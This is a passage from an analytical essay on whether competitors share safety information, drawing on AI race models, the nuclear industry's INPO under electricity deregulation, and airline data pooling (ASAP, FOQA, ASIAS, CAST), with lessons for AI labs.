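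Even in this model, companies that decide separately share less than would maximise their combined profits, because neither counts the full benefit to the other. The amount of sharing that would be best for society is higher still. So although Gal-Or and Ghose expect more voluntary sharing than Gordon and colleagues do, both papers conclude that companies left to themselves will share too little.

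### Sharing hazards and sharing progress

A company can warn a rival about a fault without revealing how good its own next product is or when it will be ready. News of a hazard affects a race differently from news of progress, which some theorists argue makes the race more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its precautions, wins. A winner with precautions of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes the level of enmity between teams, e. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

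With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, neither team gains by cutting its precautions if neither knows any capabilities, even its own. A small cut would improve a team's chance of winning, but it would also make disaster more likely in the cases where that team would have won anyway, and with these numbers the two effects balance. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

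If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness. In the formula, a team's precautions equal half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 takes precautions of 0.25. A disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, because the stronger team always wins. The overall risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead:

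leader's precautions = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader ahead by 0.2 takes precautions of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by being reckless. A leader ahead by 1 or more can take full precautions without being overtaken. The average risk over all possible leads is 42 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity between teams (e) is low and capability matters less than risk-taking (a low μ). With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the paper's formulas give a 67 percent risk of disaster when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

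Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the more capable team always wins. In real research, luck matters, and a team slightly behind may still finish first. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains a team too little to be worth the danger, and the race is safe whatever the teams know about capabilities. When luck matters somewhat less, the race is most dangerous if each team knows only its own capability. Making every team's capability public is the most dangerous option only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think openness about capabilities probably helps in a technology's early, uncertain stages, but they warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

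Knowing what a rival is doing can also make mutual restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so neither would survive to take the other's customers. When the danger is low, the companies race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can last, because each company may hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. When the danger is high enough, only restraint can last.

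Secrecy undermines this restraint in the middle range. Suppose safety knowledge advances half as fast as a company could develop its technology, and rivals see a new model only six months after the company builds it. A company that secretly starts racing can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, so companies may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, these companies can see a rival speed up and respond in time.

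Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No lab could get ahead by racing, so each would slow to the pace that suited them all. In Gan's illustrative case with three labs, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and 6 percent if they follow a common pace. But a lab that kept some research private, or published it late, would regain an advantage, so each lab has a reason to hold something back. The figures come from an assumed scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so they can't be used to predict how fast real labs would go.

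Gan's model also shows how competition can waste part of a safety lesson. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to their original pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because going fast would then be less dangerous, racing labs would put 61 percent of their computing power into making models more capable, instead of 50 percent. The risk would fall only to 66 percent, so a quarter of the safety gain would be lost. In the example at the start, a rival that sped up in the same way would reduce the value of the warning from $30 million to $22.5 million.

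In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn only how capable their rivals are, never about a fault they could fix, so the model gives no reason to oppose reports like INPO's. But an AI lab may find it hard to report a hazard without also revealing progress. A lab that warns its rivals that an AI model broke out of a secure test environment also reveals that it has a model able to do this. A report on a failed training method can save a rival months of trying it too.

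### Which way competition pushes

Competition clearly raises B and usually raises L, and both changes discourage warnings. The example of the steel mills suggests that L can stay low even between direct competitors if the knowledge is easy to rediscover, so the size of L for an AI lab depends on what a safety report has to contain.

S depends more on how outsiders react. If regulators and the public blame the whole industry for one company's accident, S can be large however fiercely the companies compete. If they blame only that company, S falls, and B probably rises because customers can switch to a safer company. How other airlines fare after a crash is evidence of which effect is stronger.

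Competition could raise or lower R. Rivals that build similar products have similar faults, so they can teach one another a lot, but each is tempted to take lessons and share few of its own. A warning does less good, making Δp smaller, if the rival responds by going faster or uses methods so different that the warning hardly applies.

Theory gives the direction of some of these changes, but the decision to share depends on their size. In the example where S is $5 billion and the company gets nothing in return, a company with leakage costs of $10 million should warn its rival as long as B is below $4 billion. If leakage costs are $50 million, it should keep quiet even if B is only $1 million. Small differences in assumptions can matter as much. Gordon and colleagues describe the benefit of sharing in nearly the same way as Gal-Or and Ghose do, as a rival's security spending multiplied by the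 fraction of its knowledge that it passes on. But in Gordon and colleagues' model this benefit only makes break-ins less likely, and nobody shares, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's it also attracts customers, and close competitors share the most.

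## What happened to nuclear safety sharing when electricity markets became competitive?

Between 1999 and 2007, nearly half of America's nuclear reactors passed to owners with no guaranteed revenue. INPO still inspected the plants and the NRC still licensed them, so the change is close to a test of whether utilities shared safety information because they were monopolies.

Restructuring opened wholesale and some retail electricity markets to competition. Numark and MacDougall report in *Nuclear Power in Deregulated Markets* that by early 2001, 25 states had adopted measures to reduce or end retail price regulation. Regulators also urged utilities to sell power stations, partly because a company that owned both the stations and the transmission lines could keep other generators out.

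According to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011), traditional utilities still owned every US nuclear reactor at the end of 1998. Between 1999 and 2002, 36 reactors became merchant plants, which sell power at market prices and have no guaranteed recovery of their costs. Another 12 followed between 2004 and 2007, bringing the total to 48 of the 103 US reactors. Most of the others stayed under cost-of-service regulation, so researchers could compare the two groups.

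The shift to competitive markets was less abrupt than the dates suggest. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states were under some form of incentive regulation, which paid owners more if their plants ran well. From 1988, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon plant in California. INPO therefore had years of experience with owners whose profits depended on output before any of them sold a reactor.

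### What a merchant plant could gain or lose

A merchant plant can't pass on to customers the $5 million a year that the hypothetical utility spent on INPO, so it has a reason to spend less. But it also loses more than that utility when it shuts down. Davis and Wolfram give the example of a two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour. Each extra hour at full power brings in $120,000. Nearly all of this is profit, because fuel costs only about $7 a megawatt-hour and the staff are on site whether the reactors run or not. If INPO's lessons prevented two days of outages a year, the added profit would cover the $5 million.

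A regulated utility had less reason to care about those two days. When a reactor was down, the utility ran more expensive plants, and its commission usually let it pass the extra cost on to customers. Commissions could refuse, but Davis and Wolfram think they rarely did so over poor operation, because bad management was hard to tell from bad luck and commissions didn't want to appear to push plants to run unsafely.

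Business stealing also works differently in electricity. A nuclear plant normally runs at full power day and night, so it can't take on the customers of a neighbour that breaks down. Coal and gas plants supply them instead, and the nuclear plant gains only if the outage raises the market price.

Suppose an accident closes a reactor for a year and raises the regional price by $2 a megawatt-hour. Another plant, with a capacity of 2,000 megawatts and running 90 percent of the time, would earn about $32 million more. But if the NRC responded by closing that plant for a month of checks, as it closed reactors of the same make after Three Mile Island, the plant would lose about $86 million in sales. With these invented figures, the accident would cost the plant's owner more than the higher price brought in. An owner whose reactor was of a different make might avoid the checks and profit from the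 accident.

Restructuring therefore exposed plants to mild competition for customers. It had little effect on secrecy, because merchant plants ran the same reactors that utilities had bought from the same vendors, and nobody was racing to develop a better one.

### Lessons from airlines, railways and British reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* in 2001, before many of the sales. The NRC had hired a team led by Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to find out what might go wrong. The team studied three industries that had opened to competition earlier, using published research and interviews with managers, unions and safety regulators.

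| | What improved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Safety went on improving. Airlines overhauled engines less often, without more engine failures. | New airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures in 1990–94, compared with 0.36 for established ones. |
| US railways | Investment in track rose nearly fivefold, and derailments and collisions fell. | Railways halved their workforce. Investigators linked some major accidents to fatigue and short staffing. |
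| British nuclear power | Plant managers paid more attention to reliable equipment and to following the rules. | Staff cuts left some technical specialities with one expert or none. |

The study concluded that deregulation can be compatible with a reasonable safety record, but that nobody should take safety for granted, since all three industries had suffered some harm. It also warned against crediting competition with the improvements, because aircraft technology had been getting better for decades, railways had become free to abandon unprofitable routes, and the British government had subsidised nuclear power. The evidence was thin in places because the team interviewed only five people about airlines and some companies were reluctant to discuss equipment failures.

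The study's most direct evidence about sharing between rivals comes from airlines. The study quotes John Nance, an aviation writer, who argued in 1986 that before deregulation airlines had always been able to talk to one another about safety, however bitterly they competed. After deregulation, he wrote, "that cooperation, if not dead, has been severely strained". He attributed the strain to a lack of time and money for meetings, not to a fear of giving away secrets.

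The five people interviewed in 1999 were more positive. Most thought that national reporting programmes and a change in managers' attitudes had helped make airline staff more willing to report safety problems, though one recalled periods of under-reporting after deregulation. But they were mainly describing what employees told their own airline or the government, and that kind of reporting could improve even while an airline told its competitors less.

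Railways show how safety information can be lost before other companies have a chance to see it. Union officials said that managers called in injured workers for formal investigations, which the workers took as a threat. Some managers' bonuses depended on the number of reported injuries, and railways competed for a yearly award for having the fewest. A safety official at one large railway admitted that supervisors had pressured workers not to report injuries, and said the railway had fired two senior officials for this the previous year. In 1997 the federal railway regulator required every railway to adopt a policy against such harassment.

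Competition may have made the pressure worse, as the unions believed, but bonuses and awards tied to low injury counts could have the same effect in a monopoly. INPO's ratings also give a plant's managers a reason to look good. INPO's teams partly guard against this by visiting the plant rather than relying only on what managers report.

Large railways shared safety information with the small lines they had sold off, and some kept the right to audit them. Most of these lines were partners that carried traffic to and from the larger network, so the large railways were not helping a rival.

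The British government split up its state-owned electricity industry and in 1996 privatised the newer reactors under British Energy. The older reactors stayed in public ownership. At Sizewell, on the east coast, old and new reactors stood side by side and had shared an emergency centre and a fire brigade. After the split, the owners put up a fence between the reactors and signed contracts for using the shared services in an accident.

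The manager of the newer plant told the team that competition had made the staff more careful. A shutdown now cost so much that managers told people not to rush, saying "We'd rather have the job done slowly but right." The manager also thought an accident would do the company far more harm than before. British Energy's plants aimed for the equivalent of INPO's top rating, although INPO did not formally rate British plants. Reports of abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station in a year. British Energy thought staff might be reporting more because they no longer feared blame, but the plants may also have had more events.

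### Did American reactors become less safe?

Most of the improvement in American reactor safety came before utilities sold any reactors. Numark and MacDougall report that the average number of significant safety events per reactor fell from 2.38 in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999. Monopoly utilities that belonged to INPO ran the reactors for nearly all of that period. Researchers who study the sales are therefore testing whether competition improved or damaged a safety record that was already much better.

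Davis and Wolfram used monthly records for every US reactor over forty years to compare the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. After a sale, a reactor's output rose by about 10 percentage points of its capacity, mainly because it had fewer and shorter outages. The gain across all the sold reactors exceeded 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5 billion. Larger companies were buying up reactors at the same time, but this consolidation explained very little of the gain.

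Davis and Wolfram also looked at scrams, which are automatic emergency shutdowns of a reactor. Scrams became less common after a reactor was sold, but if sales had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 9 percent of the time. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 percent.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) examined safety more closely using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change at plants that utilities kept from the change at the sold plants over the same period, which removes trends that affected the whole industry. Hausman also adjusted for the plants' size and technology. Relative to the other plants, the sold plants began to have fewer fires, serious NRC enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates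 are imprecise because such events are rare.

Hausman suggests that merchant owners improved maintenance and management because each safety problem that closed a plant cost them profits. This incentive would work only if the regulator was strict enough to close unsafe plants. It might also fail at a plant that was about to close permanently, since its owner would have few future profits to protect. None of the measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophic accident.

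Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems in the method and data, they found a much smaller and less significant effect, which became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. I would not read the sales as a clear gain for safety. But none of these studies found that competition had made the plants less safe, as many people had feared it would.

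They also can't show whether merchant plants went on sharing what they learned. If merchant plants had stopped reporting their faults to INPO, every plant in the country would have lost those lessons, including the plants that utilities kept, and difference-in-differences can't detect harm that falls equally on both groups. A large merchant company such as Exelon, which was due to run 18 working reactors, could even have kept its lessons for its own reactors, which would then have looked safer than the rest.

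The extra output is just as hard to interpret. Regulated and merchant plants could both learn from INPO, so merchant plants may have produced more because they had more reason to use its lessons. They may also have found better methods and kept them private.

### One shared body lost members and INPO did not

Better evidence comes from comparing INPO with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' joint research body. EPRI lost members and funding before any utility sold a reactor, so the prospect of competition was enough to weaken one kind of cooperation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study cites a survey of 80 utilities by Congress's audit office, in which 12 had left EPRI between 1994 and 1996. Utilities' payments to EPRI fell by almost a third in the same two years. Many were moving money from research that helped everyone to private research that might give them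 an advantage.

EPRI's nuclear programme seems to have lost less support than its other work, because utilities thought nuclear safety research helped the whole industry. The study doesn't describe any utilities leaving INPO. Every American nuclear utility still belongs to it, so the fall in its membership since 2007 probably reflects mergers and closures.

INPO doesn't seem to give merchant plants a weaker service either. Its executive Jeff Place told Gallier that INPO does exactly the same work at Byron, a merchant plant in Illinois, as at Koeberg, which South Africa's state-owned utility runs. Merchant and regulated plants now send INPO the same performance data, so the sharing of this data has become more uniform since the markets opened.

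William Lee, a former chairman of Duke Power, gave one reason why INPO might survive competition: it was still "in our competitive self-interest that each nuclear plant succeed". Joe Colvin, who led the industry's lobbying group, added that nuclear plants mostly competed with coal and gas, not with one another. Both men had an interest in reassuring the public, but the way electricity markets work supports their claims.

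Mergers strengthened this common interest. A company that owns a fifth of the country's reactors bears a large part of the cost if one accident leads to new rules for all of them, so it has more reason to help a careless operator. It may also have less to learn from other companies, because it can compare its own plants with one another.

However, INPO's survival does not prove that merchant plants wanted to share, because outside pressure would have kept a reluctant company in. A utility that left EPRI saved money and took little risk, but a company that left INPO would have worried its insurer and the NRC. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that NRC rules require.

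A company can also remain an INPO member but share less. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a plant's reports became shorter or vaguer after the plant was sold. The 2001 study predicted that successful companies would start charging for some of their expertise, and one of them, Constellation, had already set up a business to help other plants extend their operating lives. A plant could sell this kind of money-saving know-how and still share safety warnings, such as a report of a faulty valve, with everyone.

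I think competition for customers did little damage to the sharing of hazard information between nuclear plants. Membership stayed steady, the pool of shared data grew, and the measured safety record did not get worse. The evidence about how candid plants were is much weaker, and we can infer little from this case about companies with valuable secrets.

### Why reactor start-ups hesitated to join

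Unlike the utilities, new reactor companies design their own reactors, and many plan to own and run them too. A start-up that reports a fault in its plant may therefore reveal secrets about the product it hopes to sell.

By April 2026, INPO was struggling to recruit some of them. Camacho contacted the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors. Only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said only that they might take part in INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying what they would do, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

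Aalo gave the clearest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that INPO's model might need adapting for smaller reactors, and that it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said that start-ups question any activity that doesn't directly add to their profits, and that newcomers haven't seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable.

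Place replied that newcomers share the industry's fate too. The record of new airlines after deregulation suggests that established companies have reason to worry, though the evidence comes from only a few accidents. Place also argued that INPO's experience would still be useful because people at new plants will make mistakes and much of the equipment outside the reactor will be similar to what utilities already use. INPO has worked with a new type of gas-cooled reactor in China and has set up a committee through which newcomers can influence the support it offers them.

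When Gallier asked whether competition between developers was making cooperation harder, Place answered by talking about intellectual property and INPO's nondisclosure agreements. By April, INPO had signed such agreements with seven companies outside the supplier programme.

The list of companies that did join is evidence against competition as the main explanation. INPO's supplier programme includes eleven reactor vendors that have valuable designs and compete for orders, among them Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi, Rolls-Royce SMR, NuScale, TerraPower and X-energy. But vendors may be willing to join a supplier programme and still refuse full membership, which is more demanding because a company would have to report its plant's failures and let staff from other companies inspect it.

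Novelty explains more. Many start-ups had designed reactors but not built them, so they had no operating faults to report and little immediate use for other plants' reports. INPO had not decided how to support the pilot programme's reactors, which the Department of Energy authorises instead of the NRC. Cost probably mattered too, especially for small companies trying to meet the programme's goal of sustained nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. A company with such a target date has few engineers to spare, like the aerospace firms that stopped helping rivals before a contract deadline.

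None of the start-ups that Camacho quotes blamed secrecy or rivalry, though a company might prefer not to give that reason. The explanations will be easier to tell apart once the new plants are running, because their owners will then have faults to report and insurers to satisfy, and the NRC's rules should be clearer. If start-ups still stay out, or join but refuse to discuss problems with their designs, competition will be a much better explanation than it is now.

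## Why do competing airlines share safety data?

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out these controls, and airlines have competed on fares and routes ever since. In 1986 John Nance, the aviation writer whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study quotes, thought that airlines had begun to share less safety information. But over the next two decades they built a much larger system for pooling safety data than they had under regulation, with help from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses airlines and pilots. This growth would be surprising if companies shared safety information only when something protected them from competition.

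### A warning that stayed inside United

Regulated airlines had not been especially good at sharing safety information. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots misunderstood an air traffic controller. All 92 people on board died. As Hooey (2021) recounts in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a United crew had misunderstood a controller in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but United had no channel for warning other airlines. The warning from Davis-Besse would later fail to reach other plants in much the same way.

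The FAA started a programme to collect such warnings in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that a different organisation had to receive the reports. The FAA could suspend the licence of a pilot who admitted a mistake. The union suggested NASA, which understood aviation but had no power to punish anyone.

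The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, and it has collected more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. Two experts read each report within three days, looking for hazards that need an immediate alert. Analysts then match it with other accounts of the same event and may phone the writer for details. NASA then de-identifies the report by removing details that would show which company or person it comes from. It cuts the writer's name off the form, posts that part back to the writer as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The rest of the report goes into a public database, where any airline can read it.

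A federal rule bars the FAA from using safety reports sent to NASA in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. To encourage reporting, the FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who break a rule unintentionally and report it to NASA within ten days, though it may still record a violation. Pilots lose this protection if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

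NASA's reporting system is weak evidence about how competition affects sharing, because it began two years before airline deregulation and because employees, not airlines, decide whether to report. An airline can't easily stop a pilot from writing to NASA, but it can choose to withhold its own records, so whether it shares those is a harder test.

### From private records to a shared database

In the 1990s airlines began systematically collecting two kinds of safety data. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report their own mistakes to the airline. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union then looks for a remedy, such as extra training. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), analysts use software to search flight-recorder data from ordinary flights for unusual events, such as landing too fast. The recorder data shows events that the crew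 didn't notice or mention, while a written report can explain why an event happened.

Major airlines at first kept these data to themselves (Premium On Safety, 2013). Two crashes in 1996, which killed 110 people on a ValuJet flight and 230 on a TWA flight, pushed them to work together. In response, the White House and Congress each set up a commission, and manufacturers and airlines formed their own coalition (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). In February 1997 the White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. As the nuclear industry had done after Three Mile Island, the aviation industry organised itself while the government was still deciding what to do.

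The main result was the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. CAST studies past accidents, works out which changes might have prevented them, and agrees on the ones worth making. Airlines then adopt the changes voluntarily, and CAST measures the results. As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study and needed to know about near misses. The airlines held most of that information.

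In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a database that pools the airlines' records with radar tracks, weather reports and other public data. Technical problems caused some of the delay in launching it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, earlier projects had struggled to manage so much data. Only a few airlines joined at first, though sources differ on the number. It was seven according to ASIAS, four according to MITRE and eleven according to government auditors.

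MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the data. Each airline removes its own name and the names of its crew before sending its data. A board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives decides which questions MITRE's analysts may study, and passes the findings to CAST. One early study began with pilots in Northern California who were getting false or unnecessary warnings that they were too close to the ground. A pilot who hears many false alarms may ignore a real one. The analysts found other places with the same problem, and CAST agreed on ways to reduce the alarms.

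The four schemes give different people access and protect them in different ways:

| | Who sees names | Who sees the rest | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | NASA's analysts, until they return the name strip | Anyone | Barred, except for accidents and crimes |
| Staff reports to an airline (ASAP) | The airline, the FAA's committee member and usually the union | Other airlines, as trends in ASIAS | No fine or suspension for accepted reports, which exclude crimes and deliberate violations |
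| Flight-recorder data (FOQA) | A few people at the airline, often including a union representative | Other airlines, as trends in ASIAS | Barred, except for crimes and deliberate acts |
| Pooled data (ASIAS) | Nobody, since airlines remove the names first | Each airline, as an average to compare with its own data, and a small group at the FAA | FAA inspectors may not use the confidential data to oversee airlines |

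The FAA itself has strictly limited access to the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) counted only about 70 FAA accounts with access to confidential data. Of the inspectors and analysts who answered the auditors' survey and knew of ASIAS, 74 percent thought that seeing national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. A follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that they were still waiting to see those trends. Accident investigators get summaries only case by case, under a November 2012 agreement described by the Flight Safety Foundation. As with INPO, restricting outsiders' access is part of the reason airlines share information openly with one another.

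Airlines are less open with one another than INPO's members are. The heads of nuclear utilities see a ranking of named plants, and their staff inspect other utilities' reactors. An airline that logs in to ASIAS sees its own record beside an average. Airlines come closest to INPO's frankness at InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year where more than 500 airline safety professionals discuss problems. Airlines are therefore good evidence that competitors will pool data on hazards through a middleman, but weaker evidence that they will submit to inspections like INPO's.

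Nearly all US airlines take part. By January 2013 the database could draw on 136,000 staff reports and recorder data from 9 million flights, and by September 2020 its members accounted for 99 percent of US airline operations. The gaps in the data seem to have had little to do with rivalry. In the 2013 audit, recorder data covered only about 41 percent of airline flights, mainly because some airlines had no programme to collect it, some older aircraft lacked the equipment, and data went missing. One airline captured as little as 60 percent of its data because it had too few maintenance staff to download it. The auditors found that airlines with a staff reporting programme rarely withheld the reports.

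### How much safer did sharing make flying?

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that US airlines had carried roughly 1.25 billion people since August 2006 without a death on board. A Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009, but US passenger airlines then went almost sixteen years without another accident that killed more than one person.

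ASIAS can't have caused the 83 percent fall, because CAST was already reporting a fall of that size when ASIAS began. CAST's own work is a more plausible cause, but the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. Nobody designed the programme to separate these causes. In 2000 Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA and the industry were making most of the changes without having decided how to judge their effect. Flying had also been getting safer for a long time. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) puts the improvement at more than fortyfold over several decades, compared with about sixfold for an 83 percent fall.

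The pooled confidential data probably account for a small part of the total. Of the 76 safety measures that CAST identified between 2007 and 2013, only five came from these data. That share may understate their value, because later measures could address a risk before it caused an accident. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident to prompt them. In 2022, after ten years of work on collision risk, Denver's airport adopted a new approach path that keeps aircraft landing on parallel runways further apart.

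A crash near Buffalo exposed a gap in the pooling of safety data. Colgan Air had no working flight-data programme when one of its aircraft stalled and crashed there, and investigators thought the company might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the same type of aircraft. After the crash, the FAA urged airlines to set up voluntary programmes, and membership of ASIAS, the US system for pooling airline safety data, grew to 44 airlines by 2013.

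In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the collision. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes there in less than five years. Position data showed the two kinds of aircraft passing within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. ASIAS could obtain these data but did not monitor them. PSA, which flew the jet, belonged to ASIAS but could not see them.

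*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the Army did not take part in ASIAS and that its own safety records showed no near misses in the area. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Controllers at the airport had understood the danger and proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act. Rivalry between airlines played no part. The failure was closer to the one at Davis-Besse, since several organisations had the warning and none made sure that someone acted on it.

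### Do airlines profit from a rival's crash?

A crash can send a rival's passengers to other airlines, or it can frighten people away from flying. Stock prices give a rough measure of which effect is larger. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked at the shares of airlines that had not crashed. They measured how far each one's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had, and in effect fitted a line:

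abnormal return = a + b × overlap

The abnormal return is the part of a share's rise or fall that overall stock market movements don't explain. If a crash scares passengers away from every airline, *a* should be negative. If passengers switch to direct competitors, *b* should be positive. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a is −1 percent and b is 3 percent. An airline that overlaps with the crashed one in a tenth of its markets would lose 0.7 percent of its value, while one that overlaps in half of its markets would gain 0.5 percent. The same crash can therefore hurt an airline through shared fate and help it through business stealing, and the closest competitors are the most likely to gain overall. The nuclear utilities of 1979 had almost no such overlap.

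*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters but rose after accidents with few deaths. So S seems to exceed B only when an accident is bad enough. If AI follows the same pattern, a lab would have good commercial reasons to warn a rival about a possible catastrophe, but much weaker ones to warn it about an embarrassing fault.

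These studies measure what investors expected in the days around a crash, not whether an airline that stood to gain shared less. The nearly complete membership of ASIAS suggests that the temptation to withhold data is small, and the rarity of crashes helps explain why. If a rival's crash would bring an airline $200 million of business, and sharing a lesson would cut the rival's yearly risk of a crash by one in 10,000, the airline would give up an expected $20,000 a year by sharing. That is less than it would pay one analyst, and lessons from dozens of other airlines are easily worth more. AI products fail in public far more often than airliners crash, so an AI lab might give up much more by sharing.

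### What made it cheap for airlines to share

American, Delta and United all fly both Boeing and Airbus jets. They did not design the aircraft, and their competitors can buy the same ones, so an airline that reports a confusing cockpit display gives away nothing that sets it apart. The report also helps everyone else who flies that model. Nuclear utilities are in a similar position, although airlines compete far more. AI labs, however, build their core technology themselves and compete mainly on how good it is. They do buy some things from common suppliers, such as chips and cloud computing, and warnings about faults in those should be as easy to share as airlines' reports about aircraft.

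Airlines can also share safety information without revealing much about the things they compete on. A pilot can describe a near miss without mentioning next year's routes or ticket prices. At an AI lab, the same training process produces both a model's abilities and its faults, so the two are harder to describe separately. Labs could still share some reports without explaining how they trained their models, such as a warning that criminals were using a certain trick to get around safeguards.

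The FAA's power to punish also encourages reporting. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so can protect them from having the FAA suspend their licence. The FAA also requires an airline that finds a hazard through its safety management system to notify others who could deal with it. No US agency licenses AI models or the people who train them in this way, so a promise not to punish AI labs for what they report would offer them little unless it also covered lawsuits or came with new rules they could be punished for breaking.

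AI labs could copy aviation's use of a neutral body to hold data more easily than its practice of removing names. NASA and MITRE both have the expertise to understand a report, and neither competes with airlines or punishes pilots. But removing names works better in a large industry. More than forty airlines contribute data, so a report of a badly flown approach in a common type of jet could come from almost any of them. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so researchers at one might recognise a rival from a single detail about how it tests its models. A neutral body could publish only averages, but an average of five labs would hide little and might not teach the labs much.

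The airlines also had time. ASIAS opened 29 years after deregulation, and the jets that its members fly stay in service for decades.

### What aircraft makers tell one another

Boeing and Airbus are a closer match for AI labs than airlines are, because they design the technology they sell and have few competitors. They still work together to study why aircraft crash. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team lists both as members, along with the engine maker GE, which also represents its rivals Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce on the team. NBAA (2019), the business aviation association, counted five manufacturers in ASIAS, which says it draws on manufacturers' data.

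There is little public evidence that Boeing tells Airbus about faults in its designs, and their membership in CAST doesn't show that it does. Much of what CAST studies comes from official accident investigations, which neither company could keep secret. Manufacturers also have less choice than airlines about what they disclose, because US rules require them to report certain failures and defects to the FAA. The FAA can order every operator of an aircraft to fix a fault, and it publishes these orders, so Airbus can read about a dangerous fault in a Boeing jet without Boeing's help.

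Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals. If a manufacturer's own customers can lack such information, its competitors are unlikely to have it. ASIAS did not study the risk of this kind of failure in the 737 MAX until 2019, after the first crash.

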